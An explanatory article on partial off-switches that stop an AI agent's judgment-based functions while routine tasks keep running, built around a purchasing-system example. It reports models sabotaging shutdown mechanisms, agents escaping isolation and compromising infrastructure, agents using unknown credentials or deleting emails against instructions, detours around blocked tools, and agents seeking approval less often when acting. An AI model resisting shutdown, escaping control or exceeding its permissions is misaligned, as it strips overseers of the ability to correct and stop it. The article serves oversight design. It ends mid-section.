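# Partial off-switches for AI systems: stopping the functions that use judgment while routine tasks keep running

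## The parts of a deployed AI system and the ways to stop them

A partial off-switch halts the functions of an AI system that depend on judgment, such as choosing a supplier or deciding an exception to a rule, while narrow tasks whose results someone can check keep running. A full stop, which is what most people mean by a "kill switch" for AI, halts everything the system does. Companies now give AI systems long runs of work that mix routine steps with real decisions. A partial switch is meant to let an operator who comes to distrust the decisions stop them without giving up the routine work.

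The main argument for partial switches is that operators will use them sooner than a switch that halts the whole business. Evidence on whether operators behave this way is scattered, because there is no established literature under that name. Policy papers from the autumn of 2026 discuss narrow and broad stops of AI systems directly. Much of the practical experience of running a system with part of it switched off comes from aircraft, chemical plants and stock exchanges, and it applies to AI only by analogy.

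Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI system for purchasing. The system reads incoming invoices, matches them to orders, and pays the matched ones up to a fixed limit. It also decides what to do about disputed invoices, chooses suppliers, and negotiates terms with them. The purchasing manager finds that the system has begun to favor one supplier, and nobody can work out why. It still reads and matches invoices correctly. Stopping the whole system would end the bad choices, but it would also delay payments to every other supplier.

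### The model and the program

The manager's options depend on how the system is built. Its two main parts are the model and the program. The model is the trained network that produces text. The program is the conventional software around the model, and it holds the credentials, which are the passwords and digital keys that open the company's accounts.

A payment involves both the model and the program that runs it. The program sends the model the text of an invoice and a list of the tools the model may ask for. The model sends back text, which can include a request to pay a supplier a certain sum. If the program's own rules allow the payment, the program logs in to the payment service and makes it, so the model never has direct access to the bank account. The program then reports the result to the model as text, and the cycle starts again. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of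 how societies halt dangerous machines, says that a model asked to send an email "emits a request and nothing more". In a real deployment, the program is usually several pieces of software, including an orchestrator that drives the model and connectors that link it to each tool.

Relying on a model's cooperation is a poor way to stop it. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Moving that instruction into the system prompt, the standing text that takes priority over a user's messages, made most models more likely to resist. These tests were stylized, and in a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios models resisted about 16% of the time. But models can also comply too readily. In one documented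 case, an agent (an AI system that acts through tools) shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges at the request of a stranger who had changed a display name to match the owner's.

A stop in the program avoids both problems. Revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection works regardless of what text the model produces, because a refusal to shut down has no effect unless software acts on it.

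However, this protection is only as good as the limits on the program. A program that runs any code the model writes lets the model make new programs. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test with reduced safeguards, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet; 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents have acquired and used credentials their operators did not know about. Operators can't revoke credentials they don't know exist. The purchasing system carries much less risk, provided that its program offers a short, fixed list of tools and the company knows every account behind them.

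### Six places to halt a running agent

Perez identifies six places where someone can halt a running agent. Different parties control them, and halting the agent at any one of them leaves something running.

| Place | Who usually controls it | What a halt there does | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Ends the production of new text | Requests the model has already issued, which the program may still carry out |
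| The interfaces to tools and services | Deployer (the firm using the system) | Cuts the program off from a tool | Other tools and routes; the program may retry or substitute |
| The program's server | Deployer or cloud operator | Shuts down the software that acts | The model, and the possibility of starting the program again elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Model provider | Ends the model's replies to requests | The program, with its tool requests already under way |
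| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | Withholds processors | Chips already in use, since export controls cover acquisition and not operation |
| The power supply | Utility or data center | Cuts electricity to the machines | Everything the agent has already done elsewhere; logs may be corrupted |

The manufacturer directly controls two of these, the tool interfaces and the program's server, though it may share control of the server with a cloud operator. For the others, it has to contact whoever controls them. The division of control depends on the contract. If the manufacturer licensed a model and ran it on its own machines, it would control the model too, and the developer might not be able to intervene at all. In Colgan and colleagues' main scenario, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model and runs it in leased space, under terms that leave the developer no operational control.

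Stopping one part of a purchasing agent may not stop its orders. If the provider stops the model at ten o'clock, a purchase order the model requested a minute earlier can still go out, because the program already has the request. If the firm shuts down the program's server instead, the model keeps running for the provider's other customers, and an automatic restart on another machine could bring the agent back. If the firm blocks only the ordering system, a program that also has email access might place the order by email.

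The controls in the lower rows of the table are too coarse for the purchasing problem. A chip does the arithmetic for matching an invoice and for choosing a supplier in the same way, and nothing at that level marks one as routine and the other as a decision. Proposals for chip controls aim instead to stop a system whose operator can't or won't stop it. In September 2026 Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, described one version to Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?*. Each data-center chip would need a keep-alive message every minute and would stop working without it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, from the same month, describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that run only under a valid operating license.

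Colgan and colleagues rank six responses to an out-of-control system, beginning with monitoring and revoking credentials. They put cutting off grid power last because it is the least precise and most costly. It may also fail to stop the system. In two recent events, data centers lost their grid connection but kept running on on-site backup power.

The list of six is incomplete, and Perez does not claim otherwise. The agents in the July incident communicated through a shared repository of software components that they were supposed to read but not modify, and closing that channel would have been another way to interrupt them. Colgan and colleagues include compelled disconnection from the network, which would involve internet exchanges and the carriers that link networks. Both additions matter to an operator running many agents that share files, but not much to one running a single purchasing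 agent.

Stopping an agent at any of these sites does not undo what it has already done outside its own execution environment, a limit Perez calls the blind spot of stopping. Sent messages, completed payments and changed database entries all remain, including entries in the deployer's own systems. If the purchasing system accepted a supplier's terms last week, the manager still has to deal with that acceptance even after halting the system at all six sites.

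### Narrow and broad stops

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written with colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes levels of intervention that run from hardware and physical infrastructure to software and communications. Each level has one or more owners, who have technical control over the switch and need not be the system's developer. The actions available at each level can be "surgical or blunt". At the network level, an owner can block a single internet address or disconnect many. At the infrastructure level, an owner can halt anything from one chip to a whole data center. Feldgoise and colleagues advise officials to ask which intervention, or combination, would halt the incident with the least disruption. If an agent has escaped its contained environment without the deployer's knowledge, they say, stopping it may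 take several broad switches at once, and the owners of those switches would have to coordinate.

By late 2026 this range, from narrow to broad, was a normal part of the policy discussion. The Office of Congressman Lieu, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act then before Congress, described the bill as requiring developers to be able to throttle, suspend or fully shut down a system. But the phrase "kill switch" remained in use, and the Governor of California promised to advance the creation of one in *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). In an interview with Hall, Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School preferred to call it an ecosystem of actions that "stop, isolate, and safely degrade" a system. Frazier (2026) still wrote in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers had left some things dangerously unclear, including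 what such a switch shuts off.

A stop can be narrow in several unrelated ways. It can apply to some users and not others. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists suspension of a single account, user or "use pattern" among the required capabilities. Axios describes a commercial product with finer steps, the Agent Kill Switch from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account by blocking the credentials the agent needs. Narrowing a stop by user requires a way to tell users apart. In June 2026, a government order barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had no way to distinguish users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

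A stop can apply only to requests on certain subjects. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, which are filters that sort requests by topic; they sent questions touching cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. An operator can also take away a system's access to email, shut it down at one site, or slow all of it so that people have time to look at what it does. Perez distinguishes between hard and soft stops. A hard stop revokes the system's identity and all its authorizations, while a soft stop cuts its permissions or its access to tools and can leave the rest of it working.

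The purchasing manager needs a partial off-switch that stops the functions that exercise judgment and leaves the others running. The other ways to narrow a stop mostly can't separate the two. Stopping the system for one user would stop all the work, because it all belongs to one company account. Stopping it by subject would do the same, because all the work concerns purchasing, and stopping one server might too, because everything may run on it. Slowing the system down gives the manager time to catch a bad choice of supplier, but the system still makes the choices.

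Turning off individual features is the closest that existing instruments come to a partial off-switch. Perez reports that Microsoft, in its 2022 Responsible AI Standard, tells developers to describe their support for turning features off and how long the change takes to reach every endpoint. This would be enough to stop judgment while keeping routine tasks running if no feature combined the two.

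Narrowing by tool comes closest in practice. If the manager removes the system's access to supplier email and to the form that creates new orders, the system can no longer negotiate or place orders with the favored supplier, but it can still match invoices. The payment tool is harder to restrict because the system uses it both to pay matched invoices under the limit, which is routine, and to settle disputed ones, which takes judgment. Blocking the tool would leave ordinary suppliers unpaid, but leaving it open with no further check would still let the system settle a dispute to the favored supplier's advantage. To separate the two kinds of payment, the manager needs a test based on the discretion involved in each use of the tool, meaning the room the system has to choose when no rule settles which output is right.

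## What makes a function depend on judgment

The company's rules already determine the payee and the amount when the purchasing system pays a matched invoice. To settle a disputed invoice, the system has to weigh the strength of the supplier's complaint, the harm a delay would cause and the value of the relationship, and no rule determines how much each should count. Legal theorists and scholars of public administration have long studied this difference in the work of judges, police officers and clerks, and their definitions also apply to software with a few adjustments.

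### Discretion in law and public administration

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *The Model of Rules* (1967), distinguished three senses of "discretion", two weak and one strong. In one weak sense, officials have discretion when they can't mechanically apply the standards that bind them and must use judgment. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of a sergeant ordered to form a team of his most experienced soldiers, who must decide what counts as experience. In the other weak sense, officials have discretion when nobody can overturn their decision, as when an umpire rules that a runner reached base before the ball. Discretion is strong when the authority that grants it sets no standard for the choice, as when the sergeant may pick any five men.

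A purchasing system told to find the most reliable supplier is in the same position as the sergeant looking for experienced soldiers. If it is told only to find a supplier, it has strong discretion. Both count as discretion for a partial off-switch, because no rule settles the choice in either case. Whether a decision is final is a separate matter, since an irreversible payment can still follow a rule exactly.

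People who instruct AI agents can hand over more discretion than they realize. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction sets the goal but doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use, when it should consult the user, or whether it may pass work to other agents.

Lawyers make a related distinction between rules and standards. *Second-Order Decisions* defines a rule as something that specifies the results of individual cases fully or almost fully in advance. "Pay any invoice under $5,000 that matches an order" is a rule. "Settle disputes on reasonable terms" is a standard, since someone has to work out each time what is reasonable. McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, finds both in Vancouver's regulation of dogs. An owner who supplies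 the required details and pays the fee gets a license, which a program could easily issue. The city also requires muzzles for aggressive dogs, those with a "known propensity" to attack without provocation, and someone has to judge which dogs those are.

Discretion also comes in degrees. *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance* (Young, Bullock and Lecy, 2019) contrasts issuing parking tickets, which is narrow and constrained work, with intervening in a domestic dispute, where an officer follows procedures but has many more possible responses. Young and colleagues define discretion as carrying out tasks that require "nontrivial decisions", and call it artificial discretion when AI assists with those decisions or automates them. They analyze discretion task by task, which suits a partial off-switch because the switch has to separate tasks that one system performs. The definition's weak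 point is the word "nontrivial", which could mean either hard to get right or open to choice. Reading a badly handwritten number, for example, is hard but not open to choice, because the writer meant one particular number.

Scholars disagree about whether software can exercise discretion. McCann argues that an algorithm never does, however unpredictable its outputs. McCann sees discretion as reasoned decision-making backed by human commitment, so it lies with the people who choose the algorithm, design it, prepare its inputs and act on its results. *AI and bureaucratic discretion* (2023) argues instead that AI systems in public administration often resemble rather indifferent street-level bureaucrats, the officials who deal directly with the public. An operator doesn't have to settle this dispute. The choice of a supplier is open whether it is made by a buyer, a model or a coin toss, and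 the switch only has to take that choice away from the model.

### Autonomy, capability, generality and stakes

Discretion is different from autonomy, which means acting without a person. A function can be autonomous and have high stakes, yet use almost no judgment. An airbag controller, for example, inflates the airbag without human approval, and a mistake can kill someone. But it determines when to inflate the airbag by comparing crash-sensor readings with criteria that engineers set in advance.

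*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. It treats the level as a design decision that developers can make separately from an agent's capability. One of its examples is an agent that can use little more than a calculator but processes large volumes of sums unsupervised in the background. That agent has high autonomy and practically no discretion. A system that drafts a choice of supplier for a manager to approve has little autonomy but wide discretion over which supplier to propose.

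*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes six levels of autonomy, from a system that can act only as the people it works for dictate to one that needs no oversight. It separates autonomy from generality, goal complexity, and efficacy, which covers how much an agent can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter. A financial adviser that can execute trades has much more efficacy than one that can only recommend them, but the two exercise equal discretion if they pick the same trades on the same grounds. Goal complexity is the closest of these properties to discretion, since it rises when an agent has to balance several objectives. But planning a delivery route under dozens of constraints is also complex, even though a company can score every route with a formula.

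How much a function depends on judgment is also separate from how capable, general or important it is. Finding the prime factors of a very large number takes enormous computing power and clever methods but no judgment about the answer, which anyone can check by multiplying. Tossing a coin to choose between two job candidates takes no skill, even though the decision is wide open. A pocket calculator is useful in every trade and involves no judgment, while a program that only ranks wines does a narrow job that is almost entirely judgment. Choosing pictures for the office lobby also depends heavily on judgment, though the choice matters little.

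A manager who stopped the functions with the most autonomy or the highest stakes would stop the wrong ones. Matched payments run unattended and may move most of the money, so the manager would probably stop them first. Biased supplier recommendations might keep running if a person signs off on them.

### Three questions for sorting functions

An operator can sort most functions by asking whether a written rule determines the right output, whether an outsider can check the output against that rule, and whether competent reviewers working separately reach the same answer. A function is a bounded task if it passes all of these tests and has a fixed range of outputs, and a high-discretion function if it fails most of them.

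For a function to run without judgment, a written rule must determine its output as well as its aim. "Get good value" is a written instruction, but it doesn't determine which supplier to choose. An outsider must also be able to check the output, because a system's own explanation of what it did doesn't verify it. For example, an auditor who has the invoice, the order and the payment limit can confirm a payment without consulting the model.

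Asking reviewers to apply a rule can reveal that its wording is open to interpretation, as with the order to find the most experienced soldiers. If three buyers apply the same rule to the same fifty cases and choose different suppliers, the rule doesn't determine the choice. Agreement is weaker evidence that it does, because reviewers can share a habit or a prejudice, and several copies of one model may agree only because they are copies.

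### Measuring the room for choice

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured discretion in the training of chatbots. Part of that training relies on annotators, who read two answers to a prompt and mark the better one. Developers may also write principles to guide these choices, such as "be helpful" or "reject cruelty". Buyl and colleagues studied how often the principles determine which answer is better, and what annotators do when the principles don't.

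When an annotator compares two answers, each principle may favor one of them or neither. If at least one principle favors an answer and none favors the other, there is consensus, and the annotator has no discretion. If two principles favor different answers, they conflict, and the annotator has to decide which one takes priority. If no principle favors either answer, the annotator can pick either.

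Buyl and colleagues measure arbitrariness as the share of consensus cases in which an annotator who has a preference picks the answer that the principles disfavor. For conflicts, they measure how often the annotator sides with one principle over another, which they call supremacy. Suppose "avoid harm" and "be helpful" conflict in 100 pairs of answers, and the annotator picks the less harmful answer in 70. The supremacy of "avoid harm" over "be helpful" is then 0.7, and the reverse is 0.3. They use these figures to give each principle a weight, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results. They choose the weights so that 1 / (1 + e^(w₂ − w₁)) comes as close as possible to the supremacy of principle 1 over principle 2. A supremacy of 0.7 corresponds to a difference in weight of about 0.85. They compare two annotators by the share of principle pairs that the two rank in opposite order.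 This discrepancy is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for reversed ones.

Buyl and colleagues applied the measures to two public datasets of human preferences, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, using 21 principles from an earlier project. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of pairs. Human annotators went against a consensus 28.9% of the time in the Anthropic data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences, came fairly close to the human ranking of principles after training on the same data, with discrepancies of 14 to 21%. Buyl and colleagues then used those reward models to train language models, which had discrepancies of 44 to 71%, no closer to the human ranking than before.

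The arbitrariness figures are less reliable than they look. Buyl and colleagues had GPT-4o decide which answer each principle favored, and they acknowledge that this also requires discretion. When they tested GPT-4o as an annotator, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, which they attribute to its agreement with its own earlier verdicts. Neither dataset came with a complete list of the principles behind it, so some of the human choices counted as arbitrary may have followed a principle that wasn't among the 21.

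The method could be applied to the purchasing system's records. Suppose the company cares about price, delivery time and defect rate. The system has no discretion when one supplier is best on all three, but the criteria conflict when a supplier is cheaper but slower. The share of past orders in which the criteria conflicted or didn't distinguish between suppliers would measure how much discretion the function has. If the system kept choosing the same supplier even when every criterion favored another, its arbitrariness score would rise. This extrapolates from chatbot answers, though prices and delivery times are easier to measure than cruelty.

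### How models behave with and without a rule

If the difference between rules and judgment matters in practice, AI agents should behave differently when they follow a rule than when they use judgment. Pochampally's *DelegationBench* (October 2026) tested this for one common decision, whether to act or check with the user first.

The benchmark has 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. Each gives an instruction, context and one proposed action, and the model picks one of four responses: act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Most of the scenarios form 48 matched pairs, designed to differ in a single feature: whether the user requested the action, how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone can undo the action, or whether other people will see the result. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files,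 and the agent proposes moving a thumbnail to the trash, where it can be recovered for 30 days, in one scenario and deleting it permanently in the other.

Three computer science students labeled every scenario. Pochampally then ran each of ten models five times on every scenario, for 7,800 answers. Five came from OpenAI (three versions of GPT-5.6 and two of GPT-OSS), two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5) and two from Google (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.6 Flash). The tenth model was a preview of Qwen 3.6.

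Three of the models also worked through separate cases in which a written policy settled the answer. With policies in ordinary language, their balanced accuracy, which averages the scores on cases where the model should act and cases where it should ask, was between 97.3% and 100%. All six errors were unnecessary questions. The three models also had working tools for 17 decisions adapted from a retail benchmark. They got all 17 right and never attempted an unauthorized action.

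Results on the ambiguous scenarios were much weaker. The ten models agreed with the students' majority label between 50.6% and 73.4% of the time, compared with 47.7% for always asking for permission. Purchasing had the lowest median agreement of the six subject areas, at 49.2%, and individual models ranged from 20.0% to 90.4%.

But the three students were unanimous on only 79 of the 156 scenarios. On the simple question of whether to act, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.543, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Part of the models' low score therefore reflects the students' disagreement about the right answer. By the reviewer question, deciding when to ask is itself a high-discretion function.

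The models were sometimes stricter than the students. When the user hadn't requested the action, the share of runs in which a model acted fell by 78 to 100 percentage points across models, while the students' votes for acting fell only from 80.6% to 52.8%. Pochampally concludes that the models treat the scope of a request as a fixed limit, whereas the students treat it as a matter of judgment.

Agreement with people was a poor sign of good judgment. After seeing the benchmark, Pochampally wrote a crude keyword rule that asked for permission when certain risky words appeared. It matched the students on 69.1% of scenarios, better than eight of the ten models, but its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs. The models moved in the intended direction in 22 to 34 of them. If a company samples a function's ordinary outputs and its buyers approve of them, the function could still be as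 crude as the keyword rule. A better check is to change one fact in a case and see whether the output changes.

The models' answers also depended on how Pochampally worded and formatted the question. Switching between equivalent versions changed how often Claude Opus 4.8 chose to act by at most 4.2 percentage points, but changed GPT-OSS-20B's rate by as much as 52.5.

For a partial off-switch, the most troubling result came when the models had to do the work themselves. Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with simulated tools and gave the models a way to ask the user questions. Every model asked for the user's input less often than it had chosen to ask for permission when judging the same scenarios. The rate fell only from 19.2% to 15.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but from 47.5% to 4.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The experiment can't identify the cause because the two settings differed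 in several ways, including that the models no longer saw a proposed action. The result is still a good reason not to let a model sort its own work into routine and discretionary tasks, because a model might give sensible answers about which payments need a person's approval and then seek approval for few of them.

The comparison between explicit rules and ambiguous instructions also has limits. The cases with a written policy were separate from the ambiguous ones, so the results don't prove that adding a rule to an ambiguous scenario would have fixed the answers to it. All the main scenarios were short and synthetic, and 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility changed more than the intended feature.

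### Hard cases

Reading a smudged invoice can be difficult, but it is still a bounded task. Nobody can write a rule that turns a smudge into a digit, but the task has a clear rule, which is to record the amount the supplier wrote. An auditor can find that amount by looking at the order or calling the supplier. Young and colleagues note that machines have already taken over the reading of amounts and signatures on handwritten checks. Deciding what to do with an invoice that nobody can read is a separate function, and it is discretionary until the company adopts a rule, such as sending the invoice back.

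Flagging invoices for fraud involves several functions. A model estimates how likely an invoice is to be fraudulent, a threshold turns the estimate into a flag, and the system then acts on the flag. The estimate is a judgment because investigators can check it only later, and only for invoices they look into, and they may well disagree on borderline ones. The people who set the threshold also used discretion, because they decided how many honest suppliers to inconvenience for each fraud they catch. A system that may only hold a flagged payment for a clerk has much less discretion than one that may drop the supplier. An operator might reasonably keep the holding function on during a partial stop because its stakes are low, even though it still involves some judgment.

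Any text can be translated correctly in more than one way, though reviewers can often agree on which translations are wrong. Two translators might word "forty boxes of screws, delivery Tuesday" differently, but they would agree on the number, the goods and the day. An outsider could check all three, so this is close to a bounded task. In a letter complaining about a late delivery, however, the translator decides how angry the company sounds, and competent translators would differ on that.

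A limit on the amount doesn't remove discretion. For example, a shop's system might be allowed to refund up to $50 to any customer with good reason to be unhappy. The limit caps the loss from each decision, but the system still decides whose reason is good. If the condition were that the goods came back unopened within 30 days, the refund would be a bounded task whether the limit was $50 or $500. The purchasing system also uses discretion when it settles disputes below its payment limit, and it could favor the same supplier in each small settlement.

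Small choices can also add up to a policy that nobody wrote. Say the purchasing system pays every matched invoice by its due date but picks the order of payment itself. Each payment alone passes all three questions. But if one supplier's invoices always go first, the others wait longer for their money, and the system has in effect decided who gets cheaper credit. Buyl and colleagues worry similarly that annotators' minor choices go unnoticed and accumulate into interpretations of the principles that nobody can scrutinize. A single system may also apply the same preference to every case, where a group of clerks would vary, and *AI and bureaucratic discretion* warns of such uniformity in public agencies. The operator therefore has to ask the three questions about the pattern of outputs as well as about each one. If the system had to pay by due date, and by invoice number when dates tie, an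 auditor could check a whole month of payments against that rule.

### Sorting the purchasing system

The questions give the following results for the manufacturer's system, assuming the company has written down its matching tolerances and its order of payment.

| Function | Does a written rule fix the output? | Can an outsider check it? | Would reviewers agree? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading invoices | Yes: record what the supplier wrote | Yes, against the document or with the supplier | Nearly always | Bounded task |
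| Matching invoices to orders | Yes, within set tolerances for price and quantity | Yes, against the order | Yes, within the tolerances | Bounded task |
| Paying matched invoices up to the limit | Yes | Yes, from the order and the bank record | Yes | Bounded task |
| Settling disputed invoices | No | Only the amount, not its fairness | Often not | High-discretion function |
| Choosing suppliers | No, unless the company fixes how its criteria combine | Prices and delivery times, but not how the system weighed them | Often not | High-discretion function |
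| Negotiating terms | No | The terms agreed, but not whether better ones were available | Rarely | High-discretion function |

Matching invoices to orders is the bounded task most likely to need judgment. If the order is for a dozen office chairs at $90 and the invoice lists 12 chairs at $91, a rule with a 2% tolerance accepts the invoice. If the invoice lists "seating, 12 units", deciding whether that means the chairs takes judgment. The company can keep the task bounded by requiring matching item codes and treating everything else as an exception, but this produces more exceptions.

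Deciding which invoices count as disputed is also a function, although the original description of the system didn't list it. If the model makes that decision, it can label a disputed invoice from the favored supplier as matched, and the payment will go through as routine. The label has to come from a rule, such as one that treats an invoice as disputed if it falls outside the tolerances or either side objects to it. Controls around the model can then enforce the rule.

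These results describe functions in their setting. They would be wrong if applied to components, because the same model reads the invoices and chooses the suppliers, and the same payment tool handles both matched and disputed invoices. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that a single model can have a very different profile depending on its environment and the tools that developers attach to it, and discretion varies in the same way. Whether judgment also has a location inside the trained network is a separate question, which researchers study by altering the network.

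A company can therefore change how much discretion a function involves without changing the model. If the manufacturer decided always to take the lowest bid from a list of approved suppliers, choosing a supplier would become a bounded task. The discretion would pass to whoever wrote the list. According to McCann, rigid rules bring certainty and predictability but give up some fairness and accuracy in unusual cases. For example, the manufacturer's rule would select the lowest bidder even if that supplier were about to go bankrupt.

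A function that follows a fixed rule can also come to depend on judgment. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Rules, Standards, and Judicial Discretion*, Fagan and Levmore (2019) examine the expectation that AI will move law from standards toward finely tuned rules, and argue that machine learning is less impressive when the past is unlike the future. A purchasing rule has the same weakness. If the manufacturer starts buying from a country whose invoices carry a tax that the matching rule doesn't cover, the system has to judge whether those invoices match, at least until someone extends the rule.

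## Switches placed around the model

The manufacturer has sorted its six purchasing functions into three that should keep running and three that should stop when the manager throws the switch. The same model performs all six, and nobody can turn off only part of it from outside. A switch built around the model must instead change the permissions behind a request, the steps the program follows, who approves an action, which model answers, or which subjects reach the model.

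### Why an instruction is not a switch

The easiest way to stop the system from choosing suppliers is to tell the model not to. But agents on long jobs often replace older text with a summary to save space, and the summary can leave out that instruction. *The Missing Boundary* (2026), a study of how agents overstep their limits, tested the effect of such omissions. In one scenario, a user told an agent sorting a mailbox not to delete anything and to wait for confirmation. After the summary left out those instructions, the agent deleted three messages. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for grading how well developers have engineered an agent, calls for developers to enforce policies through gateways and platform controls as well as prompts, because an agent may ignore a prompt.

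In theory, a model might also have a reason to resist being switched off. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, quotes Stuart Russell's example of a machine that has to fetch coffee. It will fail if someone switches it off first, so it has a reason to disable its off-switch. The off-switch game, which Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) develop further in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, shows how uncertainty can remove this incentive. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to a person, and only the person knows which. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, but letting the person stop the bad action is worth 5. The advantage of waiting for the person shrinks if the machine becomes surer of what the person wants or the person makes more mistakes. Elliott Thornley proved that, under six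 assumptions about an agent's preferences and planning, an agent will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues in reply that some natural solutions reject one of the six assumptions, that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad adds that arguments from self-preservation need further premises about an agent's goals and how it weighs them. Benavoli and colleagues would rank a shutdown instruction above every task, and Conitzer explores making shutdown the agent's primary goal.

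Some models have resisted shutdown in experiments, though clearer instructions often reduced or removed that resistance. A switch outside the model doesn't depend on how the debate over this resistance is resolved.

Text that does stop a model can also stop far too much harmless work. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) introduced KILLBENCH, a benchmark for texts that a website owner could place on a page to halt a malicious agent. They also tried four such texts on harmless agents doing 250 ordinary web tasks. Without any of the texts, these agents completed 78.66% of the tasks. With the text that halted the most malicious runs, 52.90%, they completed only 0.80%. With the least disruptive text they completed 48.39%, but it halted just 6.12% of malicious runs. A third text halted 31.88% of malicious runs and left harmless agents completing 1.60% of their tasks. The best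 compromise halted 49.96% and left them completing 22.00%, a loss of 1.13 percentage points of harmless work for each point of halting.

Lee and colleagues measured this trade-off on one model, GPT-5.2, with one run per task, and made sure every agent saw the text. They suggest limiting the damage by placing the text only on pages where harm is most concentrated, such as payment pages. That wouldn't help the manufacturer, because its routine and disputed payments go through the same tool.

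### Revoking permissions

The most direct design removes the permissions that the high-discretion functions need. The program sends every tool request through a gateway, software that checks whether the function making the request has a current permission. Throwing the switch deletes the permissions for settling disputes, choosing suppliers and negotiating. The model can still send a request to place an order, but the gateway returns an error. Tallam (2026) calls this "narrowing" in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* and lists it among six ways to interrupt an agent beyond allowing or denying a request.

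*SafeHarness* (2026), a security design for agents, comes closest to a staged partial stop. It sorts tools into five tiers of risk: read-only, write, execute, network and destructive. Each permission has an expiry time and a maximum number of uses. When the system detects an attack, it can disable the destructive tools at one level and the network tools as well at the next. But the tiers don't reflect how much judgment a function uses. Disabling the network tools would probably stop the manufacturer's matched payments, which go out over a network, while a function that only reads bids and ranks suppliers could keep running.

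Permissions tied to tasks suit the purchasing problem better, because the manager has to block the payment tool for disputes but keep it available for matched invoices. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes a system in which a language model drafts a short-lived permission for each task. A deterministic program, which always gives the same answer to the same input, checks the permission before any action takes effect. The permission can narrow what the user authorized but never widen it. *AGENTCAP* (2026) tested a related scheme that, for one task, issued only the four permissions required of the eight available. Every legitimate action still went through.

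In Tallam's test version of the decision software, the check took less than ten microseconds per request. New requests fail as soon as the gateway has the updated permissions, but work already under way is harder to stop. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that has left a message in a queue and a reservation with an outside provider. Even after the operator cancels the task, revokes the agent's token (a temporary digital pass) and sees the process end, a remote worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a purchase. Zhu and Wang therefore put a fence, which rejects anything that relies on the withdrawn authority, at each service where an action takes effect. In their tests, three runs without the fence accepted a late action, while the runs with it rejected the same kind of action.

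The remote worker may also be serving another department, and shutting it down would stop that department's work too. Zhu and Wang let the worker continue only under authority that doesn't depend on the withdrawn grant. *VERA* (2026) addresses a similar problem among linked agents, in which an operator revokes one agent's grant to another but has to preserve any authority the second agent receives by another route.

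Revoking a permission doesn't stop the model from planning, and it may look for a way around the restriction. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) studies agents whose tools fail, and notes that they may retry, switch tools or try a different series of steps. It attaches security requirements to the effect of an action instead of to the tool. For instance, a file upload needs a successful scan and a valid authorization however the agent attempts it. The manufacturer would have to apply its restriction to every way of committing to a purchase, including email.

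### Replacing the model's plan with a fixed workflow

Switching to a fixed workflow takes planning away from the model. Normally the model decides what to do after each result. After the switch, the orchestrator follows steps that someone wrote in advance. For example, it fetches an invoice, has the model read it, looks up the order, compares the two, and then pays the invoice or passes it to a clerk. The model only answers one narrow question about each invoice.

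*Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (2026) proposes Skillware, a format for packaging such steps. Each step accepts only inputs of specified types, so an attempt to run an arbitrary command through an email tool fails before anything happens. If a credential is missing or the recipient is ambiguous, the step aborts instead of continuing with the model's guess.

The changeover can happen between one invoice and the next, but only if the company wrote and tested the workflow beforehand. Bounded tasks that nobody foresaw will stop along with those that require judgment. A step in the workflow can also still require some judgment. Asking the model for the quantity on an invoice leaves it little to interpret, but asking for "the reason for the extra charge" makes it interpret the supplier's justification.

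### Letting the model propose but not act

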